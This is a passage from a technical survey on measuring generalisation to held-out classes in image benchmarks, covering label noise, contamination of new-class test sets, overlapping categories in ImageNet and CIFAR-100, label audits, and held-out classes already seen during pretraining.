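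measured target accuracy = (1 − c) × true target accuracy + c × source accuracy

and the gap shrinks by the factor 1 − c. With c at 5%, a true gap of 42 points would be measured as 39.9.

#### Contamination in tests of new-class detection

In new-class detection, *contamination* means examples of known classes among data that count as new. Let A be the AUROC with correct labels, and suppose a share e of the "new" examples are really known and score like other known examples. A random "new" example is truly new with probability 1 − e, and then it outscores a random known one with probability A. Otherwise both examples are known, and either is equally likely to score higher. Therefore

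measured AUROC = (1 − e)A + e/2

With 10% contamination, an AUROC of 0.95 falls to 0.905. A perfect detector would score only 0.95.

In a class split, mislabelling usually runs in both directions. If a share f of the "known" test examples are really new, working through the four kinds of pair gives

measured AUROC = ½ + (1 − e − f)(A − ½)

When e is 10% and f is 5%, the 0.95 falls to 0.88. These formulas may overstate the drop, because an oak that someone mistook for a willow is probably atypical and may score as fairly unusual.

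Contamination has distorted published results. *In or Out?* (2023) concludes that many detectors work better than researchers had thought, because some images counted as failures showed known classes, and the detectors were right to accept them. Guo cites its finding that 20% of the images in ImageNet-O, a popular test set of new classes, contain an object from a known class. If those images scored like known ones, a detector that separated all the others perfectly still couldn't exceed an AUROC of 0.90.

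*In or Out?* introduced NINCO, a cleaner test set. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes it as 5,879 images from 64 new classes, with each image inspected by hand for known objects. People also checked the images in ImageNet-OOD, which has 31,807 images from 637 classes.

### Noisy labels in training

Wrong training labels can also change what the model learns, so target accuracy may fall even if every test label is right.

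*Accuracy on the wrong line* describes an experiment with more than 400 networks on satellite images. The networks were pretrained on ImageNet and differed in architecture, width and training settings. Sanyal and colleagues kept five kinds of object and made the world region a misleading clue, so that 90% of the training images followed a fixed pairing of region and label. They also added 50% label noise. The target set contained later images from *WILDS*.

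Whether target accuracy rose with source accuracy, as it usually does, depended on the training:

- With clean labels that the networks fitted completely, the correlation between source and target accuracy was positive.
- With noisy labels that they fitted completely, it was negative.
- With noisy labels that they fitted only partly, for example because training stopped early, it was positive but weaker than with clean labels.
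- With noisy labels but no link between region and label, it was close to zero.

The reversal therefore needed noise, complete fitting of the noisy labels, and a spurious correlation, here between region and label. Sanyal and colleagues give a plausible explanation. A network can't use an image's real content to fit a wrong label, because the content points to the right one. It has to rely on incidental details instead, and these may change in the target.

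They also prove, for a simple linear classifier, that target error can grow as the classifier puts weight on more irrelevant features. In simulations with one relevant feature out of 300 and 20% of the labels wrong, more training data raised source accuracy but lowered target accuracy. This is a worst case because they chose the shift to work against each classifier's learned weights.

The experiment also had a far higher share of wrong labels than CIFAR-100 (half, compared with 5% to 6%), so it shows that a reversal is possible, but not that one is likely in a typical class split. The result is more relevant to data scraped from the web. Clothing1M, for example, was collected from shopping sites, and 38% of the original labels are wrong in the part that also has corrected labels. If a builder finds a negative correlation on such data, it would be sensible to repeat the comparison with networks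 that stopped training early.

#### Effects on new-class detectors

Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2024), in *A noisy elephant in the room*, tested 20 detectors of new classes on 396 classifiers. They trained three network architectures on 22 sets of labels for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Clothing1M. Some sets were clean, some had real mistakes, including those from CIFAR-N, and some had artificial noise at the same rates. They trained each combination from three random starts and saved each run twice, early in training and at the end. The test labels were clean, so any drop in performance came from training.

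With only 9% noise in the CIFAR-10 labels, the median AUROC over all classifiers and detectors fell by more than 5 points. On the fine classes of CIFAR-100, the best result for a confidence-based detector was 0.80 with clean labels and 0.71 with the real mistakes from CIFAR-N. Uniform noise at the same rate lowered it further, to 0.67, although classification accuracy was similar across noise types. When mistakes are spread at random, a network can't learn which images should get lower confidence, so its confidence falls on all of them.

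The most useful result concerns known images that the classifier gets wrong. Most detectors could barely tell these from new classes. The confidence-based detector had a median AUROC of about 0.5 on this comparison, no better than guessing, and only four of the 20 reached 0.6. The overall AUROC is a weighted average:

AUROC = accuracy × AUROC on correctly classified known images + (1 − accuracy) × AUROC on misclassified ones

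Suppose a detector separates new-class images from correctly classified images with an AUROC of 0.95, and from misclassified images with an AUROC of 0.50. If the classifier is 95% accurate, the overall AUROC is 0.93. If noisy training labels reduce its accuracy to 60%, the overall AUROC drops to 0.77, even though the new classes are the same and the detector is as good as before on each kind of image. Reporting the two AUROCs separately shows whether this has happened.

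In most of these tests, the new images came from unrelated datasets such as digits and food. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also split bird and aircraft datasets by class, training pretrained networks on half of the classes and holding out the rest. They sorted the held-out classes into three levels of difficulty and added uniform noise to the training labels. More noise and harder classes each pushed AUROC towards 0.5, so you can't tell from a low score on one split which of the two caused it.

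Stopping training early improved nearly all the detectors. The detectors that worked best under label noise measured distances between image features rather than relying on the classifier's probabilities. But a better detector doesn't make two splits comparable if their training labels differ in quality, so the builder still has to measure the noise.

### Auditing the labels

An audit has people relabel a sample from each side of the split. The comparison is only fair if the procedure is the same for both:

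1. Draw equal random samples from the source and target test sets, spread evenly over the subclasses. For CIFAR-100, 1,000 images per side means 25 from each of 40 target subclasses and 16 or 17 from each of 60 source subclasses.
2. Mix the samples in random order. Hide which side an image comes from and what any model predicted.
3. Show each image with its recorded class and several similar classes, without marking the recorded one. Include example pictures and the answers "none of these" and "can't tell".
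4. Add some control images whose true class is certain, and give some of them wrong recorded labels.
5. Count the answers for each pair of recorded and corrected class, then compute the noise rate for each class and each side.
6. Correct the gap, or at least calculate its bounds.

The short list in step 3 matters because workers who had to choose among all the CIFAR-100 classes got 40% of the fine labels wrong. Mixing the source and target images protects against changes in labelling standards. Volkov and colleagues had to revise their instructions and class definitions repeatedly as annotators found new borderline cases. If annotators labelled all the source images first, such revisions would affect only the target labels.

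The pairs in step 5 show which mistakes matter. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (Lin, Krever et al., 2026) gives an example from wildlife records in Kenya, where the submitted labels gave a diversity score of 8.16 and the labels checked by experts gave 4.94. Mistaking cattle for a lion adds a rare species, while confusing two common species changes the score little. In a class split, the important mistakes are those that change an image's superclass or move the image across the split.

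#### How many labels to check

At a noise rate of 6%, about 540 images per side are enough to estimate each rate to within 2 points. Estimating the difference between the two rates with the same precision takes about 1,080 per side. With 25 images from a single class, the standard error is almost 5 points, so per-class rates are useful only for spotting classes with very high noise rates.

Lin and colleagues show that choosing which labels to check can save work. Their method checks more labels from the classes where corrections are hardest to predict, then weights the results to keep the estimate unbiased. It needed a median of 790 checks to estimate the label noise in CIFAR-10N to within 2 points, compared with 1,434 for a random sample. On ImageNet, however, it needed 1,394 checks, compared with 748 for a random sample. The random-sample figures assume a sample size fixed in advance and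 a known true variance, whereas the adaptive method lets the auditor stop at any point.

#### Allowing for the annotators' mistakes

Annotators make mistakes too, and the control images show how often. Let q be the share of labels that they flag as wrong, s the share of truly wrong labels that they catch, and r the share of correct labels that they flag by mistake. Then

noise rate = (q − r) / (s − r)

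Guo used controls, images whose labels were known to be right or wrong, when auditing part of ImageNet-Hard, a test set of images that an earlier model misclassified. The annotator judged 41% of the audited labels wrong, but caught only 10 of the 14 wrong labels among the controls and flagged none of the correct ones. Dividing 41% by 10/14 to account for the missed errors gives an estimate of 57%. The interval around that estimate ran from 40% to 90%, so 14 controls with wrong labels are too few for a precise estimate.

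AI models can help find wrong labels, but they may miss a larger share in one set than in the other. Guo counted a label as wrong if both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol rejected it. This method caught 47% of the wrong labels in a random sample of ImageNet images and 68% in a sample that classifiers had failed on. On ImageNet-A, it caught only 7% of the wrong labels that the human annotator found. If the target set is harder than the source set, such differences could create a false difference in measured label noise, so each set needs its own controls.

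A sample can also underestimate the error rate. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) reports that an earlier sample of scanned documents gave a rate of 8.1%, while a review of the whole training set found 8.97%. The difference is larger than chance would explain. People who review a whole category may notice more borderline cases than people who see only a sample. This matters less when both sides of a comparison go through the same kind of review.

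#### Correcting the gap

With estimated noise rates, a builder could solve the accuracy formula for A, but this assumes uniform noise. It is better to use the corrected labels directly. For each side,

corrected accuracy = measured accuracy on all images + (answers that became right − answers that became wrong) / images checked

Suppose the measured accuracies are 88.2% on the source and 81.1% on the target, and annotators check 1,000 images from each. They find 20 wrong labels in the source sample. With those corrected, 18 more of the classifier's answers are scored as right and none are newly scored as wrong, which raises source accuracy by 1.8 points to 90.0%. In the target sample they find 100 wrong labels. Correcting them makes 88 answers newly right and 3 newly wrong, which raises target accuracy by 8.5 points to 89.6%. The gap falls from 7.1 points to 0.4, with a margin of error of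 about 2 points from the audit alone.

If annotators couldn't decide on some images, the builder should calculate the gap twice, once treating those labels as correct and once as wrong. On ImageNet-A, for example, Guo's annotator marked 60 of 200 images unclear, so the noise rate could be anywhere from 7% to 37%. If many of the unclear images are in one class, its definition may be too vague to separate it from other classes.

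The audit should also include a sample of training images from both sides, because the test labels can't show how many target images have entered training. If many have, relabelling the whole corpus and redoing the split is safer than adjusting the score.

### Why confidence is a poor filter

Deleting every image on which a model confidently disagrees with the recorded label, without an audit, removes some wrong labels but also removes correctly labelled images that are hard for the model to classify. Of the 2,235 CIFAR-100 test images that Northcutt and colleagues' algorithm flagged, the crowdworkers found 1,650 to be correctly labelled. Deleting all the flagged images would have discarded nearly three correctly labelled images for every mislabelled one.

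A shifted split makes this worse, because a classifier trained only on the source is often confidently wrong about unseen subclasses. In Su and colleagues' test on Living-17, ResNet-50 scored 89.2% on the source and 56.8% on the target. If a filter deleted 10% of the source images and 40% of the target images, all of them images that the network got wrong, the accuracies would rise to 99.1% and 94.7%. The gap would shrink from 32.4 points to 4.4, because the filter would have removed the evidence of the shift along with the noise.

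A model can still help to decide which images people check first. The builder should train it on examples from both source and target, using cross-validation so that it never scores an image it was trained on. The builder should change or remove a label only after a person has checked it, and should apply the same rule to source and target.

Images whose labels pass a human check can still make a hard test. Guo started with 5,735 ImageNet images that at least 50 of 66 classifiers got wrong, and kept the 444 whose recorded label was the only one assigned in both of two independent relabellings. Other models' average accuracy rose from 22% on the full set to 44% on the verified images. Much of the apparent difficulty came from bad or incomplete labels, but the models still got more than half of the verified images wrong.

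## Generic and overlapping categories

A photograph of vanilla ice cream can correctly be labelled "frozen dessert". But if *ice cream* is a known class and *frozen dessert* is a held-out one, the photograph counts as new even though it shows a known class. Relabelling images one by one won't reveal that *frozen dessert* is on the wrong side of the split, because each label fits its definition and the fault is in the list of classes.

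Such a fault can do more damage than scattered wrong labels because it can affect most of a class's images in the same way. The risk is highest with *generic categories*, which are so broad, abstract or residual that their examples have little in common or also belong to other classes.

### How a correct label ends up in the wrong place

Most documented cases come from ImageNet. Researchers usually treat its standard 1,000 classes as known and take new classes from the larger ImageNet-21K. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) traces many of the resulting mistakes to WordNet, which supplies the class names and hierarchy for both.

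The simplest mistake is to put a parent class and its child on opposite sides of the split, as with frozen dessert and ice cream. Hascoet, Ariki and Takiguchi (2019), in *On zero-shot recognition of generic objects*, measured how much this can distort a score. Their models had to classify images from classes they had never seen, using only information about the class names. When shown cathartids, the vultures of the Americas, the models tended to answer "vulture", a training class, which counted as an error. One simple model had an official accuracy of 1.9%, but between 16.0% and 41.1% of its answers were right. The lower figure also includes answers that name a parent of the recorded class. The upper figure adds answers that name a child, which may or may not be right for a given image.

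A program can remove parent and child classes, but only where WordNet links them. *Herbivore* contains pictures of cattle, yet WordNet doesn't connect the two classes. *In or Out?* gives the example of *police dog*, which mostly shows German shepherds but is neither a parent nor a child of any other dog class.

Abstract categories make poor superclasses because their members can look very different. WordNet's "covering" includes umbrellas, roofs, pyjamas, window shades and football helmets. Training on pyjamas and helmets gives a classifier no visual basis for labelling a window shade "covering". WordNet also allows a class to have several parents, so superclasses can overlap. Santurkar and colleagues found that "covering" and "commodity", two superclasses from an earlier automatic grouping, share 49 ImageNet classes. A bow tie belongs to both, so a classifier can label it correctly and still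 be marked wrong.

Some classes are distinct in principle but almost impossible to tell apart in a photograph. A viola is slightly larger than a violin, but this is hard to see unless they are side by side. Pictures of a *basin* and a *lakeside* can be just as hard to separate, although the two are far apart in WordNet. In tests of new-class detection, a detector looks worse than it is if one of two near-identical classes is treated as known and the other as new. If the classifier has to predict a superclass that both share, splitting them between the training and test sets makes the test too easy.

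The *BREEDS* tasks have at least one case of overlapping categories. In Nonliving-26, the superclass "digital computer" has laptops in the source and notebooks in the target. If a network did as well on notebooks as on source images, the overall gap of about 39 points between source and target accuracy would shrink by only 0.7, because notebooks are one of 52 target subclasses. But notebooks make up half of the target images for "digital computer", so the network would seem to generalise much better on that superclass than it does.

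Objects that appear together are harder to catch because their definitions don't overlap. An aqualung is a breathing device and a scuba diver is a person, but nearly every picture of either shows a diver wearing an aqualung. In other classes, only some images have the problem. A photograph labelled *table knife* may include a plate, and one labelled *striped* may show a zebra. *In or Out?* calls this *incidental* contamination, as opposed to *categorical* contamination, where the class itself overlaps with a known one. Dropping classes removes categorical contamination, but removing incidental contamination requires looking at every image.

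### Residual labels

A class called "other" is defined only by what the remaining classes leave out, so its members may have nothing in common.

For *Few-NERD* (2021), Ding, Xu and colleagues had annotators mark the names in 188,238 Wikipedia sentences and sort them into 66 fine types within eight groups. The types, listed in *Type-Aware Decomposed Framework for Few-Shot Named Entity Recognition* (2023), include "person-other", "location-other", "product-other" and "event-other". Ding and colleagues trained a standard language model on a random split, with all 66 types in both the training and test sets. In almost every group, the "other" type had the lowest F1. They suggest that the meaning of these types is too sparse for a model to recognise.

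Since nothing was held out, shift can't explain the low scores. If a builder put the "other" types in the target, the same low scores would look like a failure on unseen classes. The control described earlier would expose the problem, because a classifier trained on the target would also do badly on those types.

The contents of a residual class also depend on which other classes are on the list. During trial annotation, Ding and colleagues noticed many mathematicians, physicists and other researchers, and created a "scholar" type for them. Without it, these names would presumably have gone into "person-other". If a builder removes a class from the list and lets its examples fall into "other", the training data will still contain examples of the supposedly unseen class.

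Few-NERD's shifted splits have a similar problem. When a training sentence contains a name of a held-out type, Ding and colleagues relabel the name "O", the label for words that aren't names. This hides the new type but also teaches the model to ignore such names, much as leaving refrigerators unlabelled teaches an object detector to treat them as background. In one split, they limited the damage by choosing groups that required the least relabelling.

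The CIFAR-100 superclass *non-insect invertebrates* is effectively an "other" category, containing crabs, lobsters, snails, spiders and worms. If the training set includes only the crabs, lobsters and spiders from this superclass, a classifier may label worms as reptiles because they look like snakes.

### The streetcar in CIFAR-100

The clearest case of overlap in CIFAR-100 is the pair of vehicle superclasses, which no visible feature separates. As in the earlier example, a held-out train looks like a streetcar from the other superclass, and a held-out streetcar likewise looks like a train.

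Suppose a split holds out bicycles and motorcycles from *vehicles 1*, and rockets and streetcars from *vehicles 2*. The classifier then learns *vehicles 1* from buses, pickup trucks and trains, and *vehicles 2* from lawn mowers, tanks and tractors. A streetcar is a long passenger vehicle with rows of windows, usually on rails. Given the source images, *vehicles 1* is the sensible answer, but it counts as an error. A classifier that relied on a cruder cue, such as background colour, might score higher on streetcars. Tractors can cause a milder version of this problem because some of them look like pickup trucks.

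Streetcars are one of 40 target subclasses, so putting all of them in the wrong superclass lowers average target accuracy by 2.5 points. It lowers accuracy on *vehicles 2* by 50 points, which could easily be mistaken for a dramatic failure to generalise. If two subclasses from each superclass are randomly assigned to the target, 36% of splits have streetcars in the target and buses or trains in the source. Streetcars are in the target in 40% of splits, and buses or trains remain in the source in 90% of those.

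A builder who uses two source and two target subclasses per superclass must discard the fifth, which can be the streetcar in its superclass. Another option is to merge the two vehicle groups and draw five of their ten subclasses, which keeps the superclasses equal in size and leaves 19 labels. The fairest way to report results on an existing split is to give two accuracies, one that counts "vehicles 1" as wrong for a streetcar and one that accepts it.

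The categories *medium-sized mammals* and *large carnivores* overlap as the vehicle categories do. Foxes are in the first and wolves are in the second, so a model may give a held-out fox the wolf's label with equally good reason.

### Repairing the hierarchy

Santurkar and colleagues kept nearly all their images and changed the hierarchy above them. They edited WordNet by hand with four operations:

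- *Collapse* a category: remove it and connect its parents directly to its children. This gets rid of needless levels.
- *Insert* an empty category above another one, which pushes the lower one further from the root. This puts categories of similar breadth at the same depth.
- *Delete* a category and all its links. This removes abstract groups such as "covering".
- *Add a link* from a category to a new parent, so that the children of a deleted group have somewhere to go.

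After these edits, umbrellas were under "accessory" and tile roofs under "man-made structure" in Entity-13, the task with the broadest superclasses. Every category had a single parent, so a bow tie could no longer belong to two superclasses. Santurkar and colleagues also dropped some ImageNet classes that didn't fit anywhere.

The repair helped the crowdworkers in the test described earlier, but some odd groupings remain. In Entity-30, the "footwear" category includes maillots (swimsuits or dancers' tights) in the source and knee pads in the target. Neither is footwear, and a classifier trained on clogs and running shoes is unlikely to learn to recognise knee pads.

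### Removing doubtful classes

For new-class detection, rearranging the hierarchy isn't enough, because a doubtful image would still count as either known or new. Yang and colleagues therefore removed doubtful classes. Their test set, ImageNet-OOD, takes its new classes from ImageNet-21K, so that known and new images come from the same collection procedure. They applied four filters:

1. Remove the 1,000 known classes and all their ancestors and descendants in WordNet.
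2. Remove everything under "organism", because WordNet mixes biological ranks with everyday groups such as herbivores.
3. Remove classes that lie inside the likely decision boundary. If the only known classes are dogs and vehicles, a network may have learned to separate animals from vehicles, and it is then unclear whether a cat is new. Yang and colleagues widened each known class to a category just below an ancestor it shares with another known class, and dropped the candidates inside these wider categories.
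4. Inspect the remaining classes and the most suspicious images by hand.

The first two filters left 5,074 candidates. Yang and colleagues then compared each known class only with its *sisters*, the classes with the same direct parent. A microwave's sisters, for example, include ovens and coffee makers. This left 13,831 pairs to compare, whereas comparing every candidate with every known class would have required more than five million comparisons. The selection took 20 hours, and a final review of the 1,000 images most similar to known ones took another six. After this review, 637 classes remained.

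The shortcut assumes that classes in different branches rarely look alike. Scuba divers and aqualungs are a counterexample, and only the final review caught them. The published list of 637 classes also has a few questionable entries. It includes tank engines, which are steam locomotives, and *steam locomotive* is one of the 1,000 known classes. It also includes nurses, firemen and astronauts, although WordNet counts people as organisms. These few entries can't change the averages much, but 26 hours of checking was not enough to make the list fully clean.

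### What the cleaner set showed

Yang and colleagues tested nine detectors on 13 convolutional networks trained on the 1,000 known classes. The table gives the average AUROC. OpenImage-O is another hand-checked set of new classes, but its photographs come from a different source. In the last column, the images of known classes are sketches, and the images of new classes are ordinary photographs from ImageNet-OOD.

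| Detector | OpenImage-O | ImageNet-OOD | Known sketches against ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.846 | 0.798 | 0.464 |
| Max-Cosine | 0.858 | 0.807 | 0.380 |
| Max-Logit | 0.879 | 0.805 | 0.410 |
| Energy | 0.876 | 0.799 | 0.399 |
| ViM | 0.889 | 0.798 | 0.318 |
| ASH-B | 0.901 | 0.795 | 0.418 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.760 | 0.648 | 0.307 |
| ReAct | 0.827 | 0.634 | 0.369 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.760 | 0.593 | 0.263 |

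The largest gain over plain confidence was 0.055 on OpenImage-O and 0.009 on ImageNet-OOD. Every value in the last column is below 0.5, so all nine detectors tended to rank a sketch of a known class as more unusual than a photograph of a new one, a mistake that confidence made least often.

Sketches may be further from the training images than new objects are. To allow for this, Yang and colleagues compared groups of images at similar distances from the known ones, as measured by a separate network. ViM, Energy and ReAct still flagged art and other renditions of known classes more readily than new classes. The difference wasn't statistically clear for confidence. In one example, the researchers zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich, and the network still recognised the ostrich with 98% confidence. But ViM, which had rated the original as more familiar than 99% of the ImageNet-OOD images,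 rated the zoomed-in version as more familiar than only 62%.

They also ran detectors on networks with random weights. An untrained network has no known classes, so a detector should score about 0.5 on anything. Scores on ImageNet-OOD were close to that. Blurred photographs scored above 0.5 and noisy ones below it, which means the detectors were reacting to image properties unrelated to class.

Max-Logit's small gain over confidence came only from better separating new classes from known images that the network misclassified (0.618 compared with 0.547). Against correctly classified known images, it was slightly worse (0.863 compared with 0.869). The gain helps if the aim is only to find new classes, but not if the detector should also catch the network's mistakes.

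#### Results since 2025

The finding that newer detectors add little seems to hold for older networks but not for current ones. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) collected 655 images from ImageNet's validation set that show none of the 1,000 classes. One shows a Denison barb, a small fish, which the original annotators had labelled an electric ray. With a ResNet-50, the best of 21 detectors had an AUROC of 0.742, compared with 0.718 for confidence. With EVA02-L, a large transformer, the figures were 0.842 and 0.744.

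The known and new images come from the same validation set, so a difference in image source can't explain that lead of almost ten points. It could have explained an earlier result on NINCO, where several feature-based detectors clearly beat confidence on a pretrained transformer. But EVA02-L had also been trained on ImageNet-21K, so it may already have learned some of the "new" objects.

### How contaminated are other test sets?

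The team behind NINCO looked at 400 random images from each of the most popular test sets for ImageNet models and counted those that showed a known class. *In or Out?* reports these shares, which leave out unclear images:

| Test set of "new" images | Images showing a known class (%) |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5 |
| Species | 57.0 |
| SSB-easy | 53.4 |
| SSB-hard | 41.6 |
| Textures | 25.6 |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2 |
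| OpenImage-O | 4.9 |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5 |

SSB uses classes chosen by their distance from the known classes in WordNet. Its "easy" set, meant to be further away, was more contaminated than its "hard" set, so distance in the hierarchy is poor protection against contamination.

Contamination lowers every detector's score, as the formula in the previous section shows, but it can lower the better detector's score more. In one photograph, a flying fox hangs in front of some oranges, and *orange* is a known class. A strong transformer recognised the oranges and accepted the image, which counted as an error. A weaker ResNet-50 classified the animal as a squirrel monkey, but with such low confidence that it rejected the image, which counted as correct. *COSTARR* (2025) describes the same pattern in Places and SUN, where some of the images that its own detector accepted and a rival rejected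 did show known classes.

This effect is clearest in the *miss rate*, the share of new images that a detector accepts when its threshold lets through 95% of known ones. On Species, removing the contaminated images lowered the miss rate by 33.2 points for the Mahalanobis detector and 25.6 points for confidence, so the contamination had hidden part of the Mahalanobis detector's lead. Rozumnyi and colleagues made a similar comparison with EVA02-L on 11 test sets, using the best detector for each. The average miss rate was 22.6% on the full sets and 12.2% on the cleaned samples. On SSB-easy, it fell from 30.0% to 7.3%.

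Object detection has the same problem. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) reports that the standard test sets of "new" objects contain known ones, some labelled and some not. Filtering by label would miss the unlabelled ones.

### What cleaning costs

Cleaning narrows the range of classes. ImageNet-OOD has no animals, so it can't show whether a wildlife camera's classifier would detect an unfamiliar species. NINCO includes many species, but it has only 64 classes, which its creators picked by hand. *ICONIC-444* (2026) adds that neither set lets users explicitly control how finely the known and new classes are divided.

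Removing doubtful images can also make the target artificially easy, because they tend to be the ones nearest to the known classes. EVA02-L's best miss rate was 18.8% on ImageNet-OOD and 16.9% on NINCO, but 65.0% on the 655 images that Rozumnyi and colleagues collected. More than half of those images show a close relative of the class in the original label, such as a different breed. The 65.0% isn't typical, because the original labellers had already got every one of these images wrong. A system's miss rate in ordinary use probably falls between the results from the two kinds of test set.

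Even that set leaves out the most doubtful cases. Of the 2,597 candidate images, 655 were new, 962 showed a known class, and the annotators couldn't settle the other 980. Nobody can score a detector on an image whose correct answer is unknown, so some images have to be left out.

Filtering with a model is riskier. Hascoet and colleagues kept only images that a network trained on the test classes could classify correctly. They argue that a test of unseen classes should measure performance relative to ordinary training, and the filter makes sense for that purpose. But it removes hard images along with ambiguous ones, so applying it only to the target would shrink the shift gap just by making the target easier.

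A class that confuses a detector isn't necessarily ambiguous. A transformer using NINCO's best detector accepted 98% of Galápagos fur seal pictures as known, mostly mistaking them for sea lions. Yet a network trained on ImageNet-21K, which has a fur seal class, labelled 92% of the same pictures correctly. The difference is therefore visible in the photographs, so the class belongs in the test. Removing a class is justified when informed people, or a classifier trained on both that class and the known class it resembles, can't tell the two apart either.

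### A checklist for class lists

The checks are best done before any training, so that the scores can't influence which classes stay:

1. **Look at the images before trusting the name.** Volkov and colleagues had annotators study each ImageNet class and write a working definition first, because the names often misdescribed the images. About 50 random images per class is a reasonable start.
2. **Identify classes by code, not by word.** *Cairn* is both a pile of stones and a breed of dog in ImageNet, and 38% of its classes share a name with another class.
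3. **Search for parents and children across the split.** Put both on the same side or drop one.
4. **Compare sister classes, then visual neighbours.** For each target class, find the source classes with the most similar features in a pretrained network, whatever branch they are in. This can reveal missing links and objects that appear together.
5. **Name the visible features that unite each superclass.** If there are none, divide the group or remove it. Give every subclass a single parent.
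6. **Be suspicious of very small classes.** Hascoet and colleagues found that vague ones such as "covering" and "chair of state" had few images, probably because annotators couldn't agree on them.
7. **Keep residual classes out of the target.** If one stays in the source, search it for members of the held-out classes.
8. **Have people place the target classes using only source images.** If they put streetcars with buses, change the groups.
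9. **Check the files as well as the list.** *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes a benchmark whose "new" class was still in the data used to fit the detector. The detector had learned to treat that class as normal, which reversed its scores.
10. **Publish what was removed and why.** Give the score with and without the doubtful classes, and apply the same rules to source and target.

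## Held-out classes that a pretrained model has already seen

A class list can pass every check and still contain target classes that appeared in the model's pretraining data. Most developers start with a network pretrained on a much larger collection and fine-tune it on the source. If that collection included willows, the network has been trained on willows even if the source leaves them out.

### Three degrees of exposure

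Pretraining data can overlap with a held-out class in three ways:

- *The same images*: the data include some of the test images, or near copies of them.
- *The same class with its name*: the data include other pictures of willows, with "willow" as the label or in the caption.
- *Similar images without the name*: the data include willows with no label, related trees, or other pictures in the same style as the test images.

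A few copies of test images in the pretraining data can inflate target accuracy only slightly. If 3% of the target test images have copies there, memorising them can raise target accuracy by at most 3 points.

Pretraining pictures labelled with the class name matter more because they can affect predictions on every test image of the class. A network that can already recognise willows only has to learn that they are trees, and it may have learned that from captions too. Target accuracy rises and the shift gap usually shrinks, even though the source contained no willows. In new-class detection, AUROC also tends to rise because the features already separate willows from oaks.

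Similar images without the class name usually help less, because they improve the model's features without teaching it the label. They can even lower target accuracy, as the sketch experiment below shows.

A model pretrained on the held-out classes has normally seen the source classes too. Pretraining may then raise accuracy on both by the same amount, so a wide gap between the two accuracies isn't evidence that the held-out classes were unseen.

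### The correction in zero-shot learning

In *zero-shot learning*, a system has to use descriptions to name classes for which it has no training images. For example, it might learn what stripes and hooves look like from other animals, then recognise a zebra from a list of its attributes.

Xian, Schiele and Akata (2017), in *Zero-Shot Learning*, compared ten methods using image features from a network pretrained on the usual 1,000 ImageNet classes. Some of the supposedly unseen test classes were among those 1,000, including chimpanzees, giant pandas and hippopotamuses. Xian and colleagues made new splits with the same number of test classes, none of them in the 1,000, and ran the methods again. Averaged over the ten methods, the accuracies were:

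| Dataset | Old test classes found in ImageNet | Old split (%) | New split (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWA (animals) | 6 of 10 | 70 | 54 |
| aPY (animals and objects) | 7 of 12 | 33 | 33 |
| SUN (scenes) | 6 of 72 | 53 | 50 |
| CUB (birds) | 1 of 50 | 48 | 47 |

The 16-point fall on AWA and the nearly unchanged scores on the two datasets with little overlap are consistent with exposure having inflated the old scores. But aPY had almost as large a share of exposed classes as AWA, and its average didn't fall, even though the new split had less than half as many training images. The new splits replaced the test classes, so difficulty changed along with exposure, and the drop on AWA may be partly due to animals that are harder to classify.

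Testing on the same classes after changing which ones appear in pretraining would separate the effect of exposure from that of class difficulty. If that takes too much compute, a builder can compare exposed and unexposed target classes, and use a network trained from scratch to estimate how much of the gap comes from difficulty. Suppose a pretrained network scores 75% on the exposed classes and 60% on the unexposed ones, while a network trained from scratch scores 50% and 45%. The exposed classes seem to be about 5 points easier, so roughly 10 points of the pretrained network's 15-point gap would be due to exposure.

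The correction also changed the ranking of methods. A longer version of the paper, also called *Zero-Shot Learning* (2017), covers 13 methods. One of them, SAE, ranked first on the old AWA split with 80.6% and ninth on the new one with 53.0%.

Held-out classes need to be checked against the dataset used to pretrain the features, which isn't always ImageNet. Xian and colleagues found that a published SUN result of 62.8% relied on features pretrained on Places, a scene collection that shares classes with SUN. With ImageNet features, the same method scored 59.1%. Classes with different names can also overlap, so *A New Split for Evaluating True Zero-Shot Action Recognition* (2021), which extends the correction to video, compares classes by appearance as well as by name.

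### Retraining CLIP on filtered web data

Overlap is harder to avoid with CLIP, which was trained on 400 million web images and their captions. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced CLIP, describes a search of the training data for copies of test images from 35 datasets. The search found none for nine of the datasets, which were mostly synthetic, specialised or newer than CLIP's training data. According to the paper, removing copies before training would require knowing every test in advance.

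*No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024) reports that pretrained models tend to recognise a concept better the more often it appears in their pretraining images and captions. CIFAR-100 is one of its test sets.

Two studies led by Prasanna Mayilvahanan retrained CLIP on filtered versions of LAION, an open collection of web images. The earlier one, *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023), removed the images most similar to the test images. One test set was ImageNet-Sketch, which has sketches of the ImageNet classes. About 3.1% of its sketches had near copies in LAION, compared with 0.04% in the ImageNet training set. CLIP correctly labelled up to 69% of the sketches with copies, but 35% of those with nothing similar in LAION.

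That difference might only mean that common subjects are easier. The team therefore found each test sketch's closest match in the ImageNet training set and deleted every LAION image that was more similar to the sketch than that match. This removed 8.3 million of about 201 million images. Accuracy on the sketches fell from 50.2% to 44.8%, while a typical ImageNet-trained network with the same accuracy on photographs would score about 14%. The most similar images therefore explained only about 5 points of the roughly 36-point lead.

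The filtered data still contained millions of other drawings. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, trained a classifier to tell photographs from *renditions*, such as drawings and paintings. They used it to collect 57 million photographs, then trained CLIP on these and on two other collections of the same size. The accuracies on test sets cleaned with the same kind of classifier were:

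| Training images | Photographs (%) | Renditions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| Random web images | 37.0 | 39.6 |

The two studies' results are compatible. Close matches to the test images account for little of CLIP's accuracy on drawings, but more than half of that accuracy disappears when the training data contains no renditions. The later result does, however, challenge the earlier study's suggestion that CLIP had learned features general enough to handle a new style.

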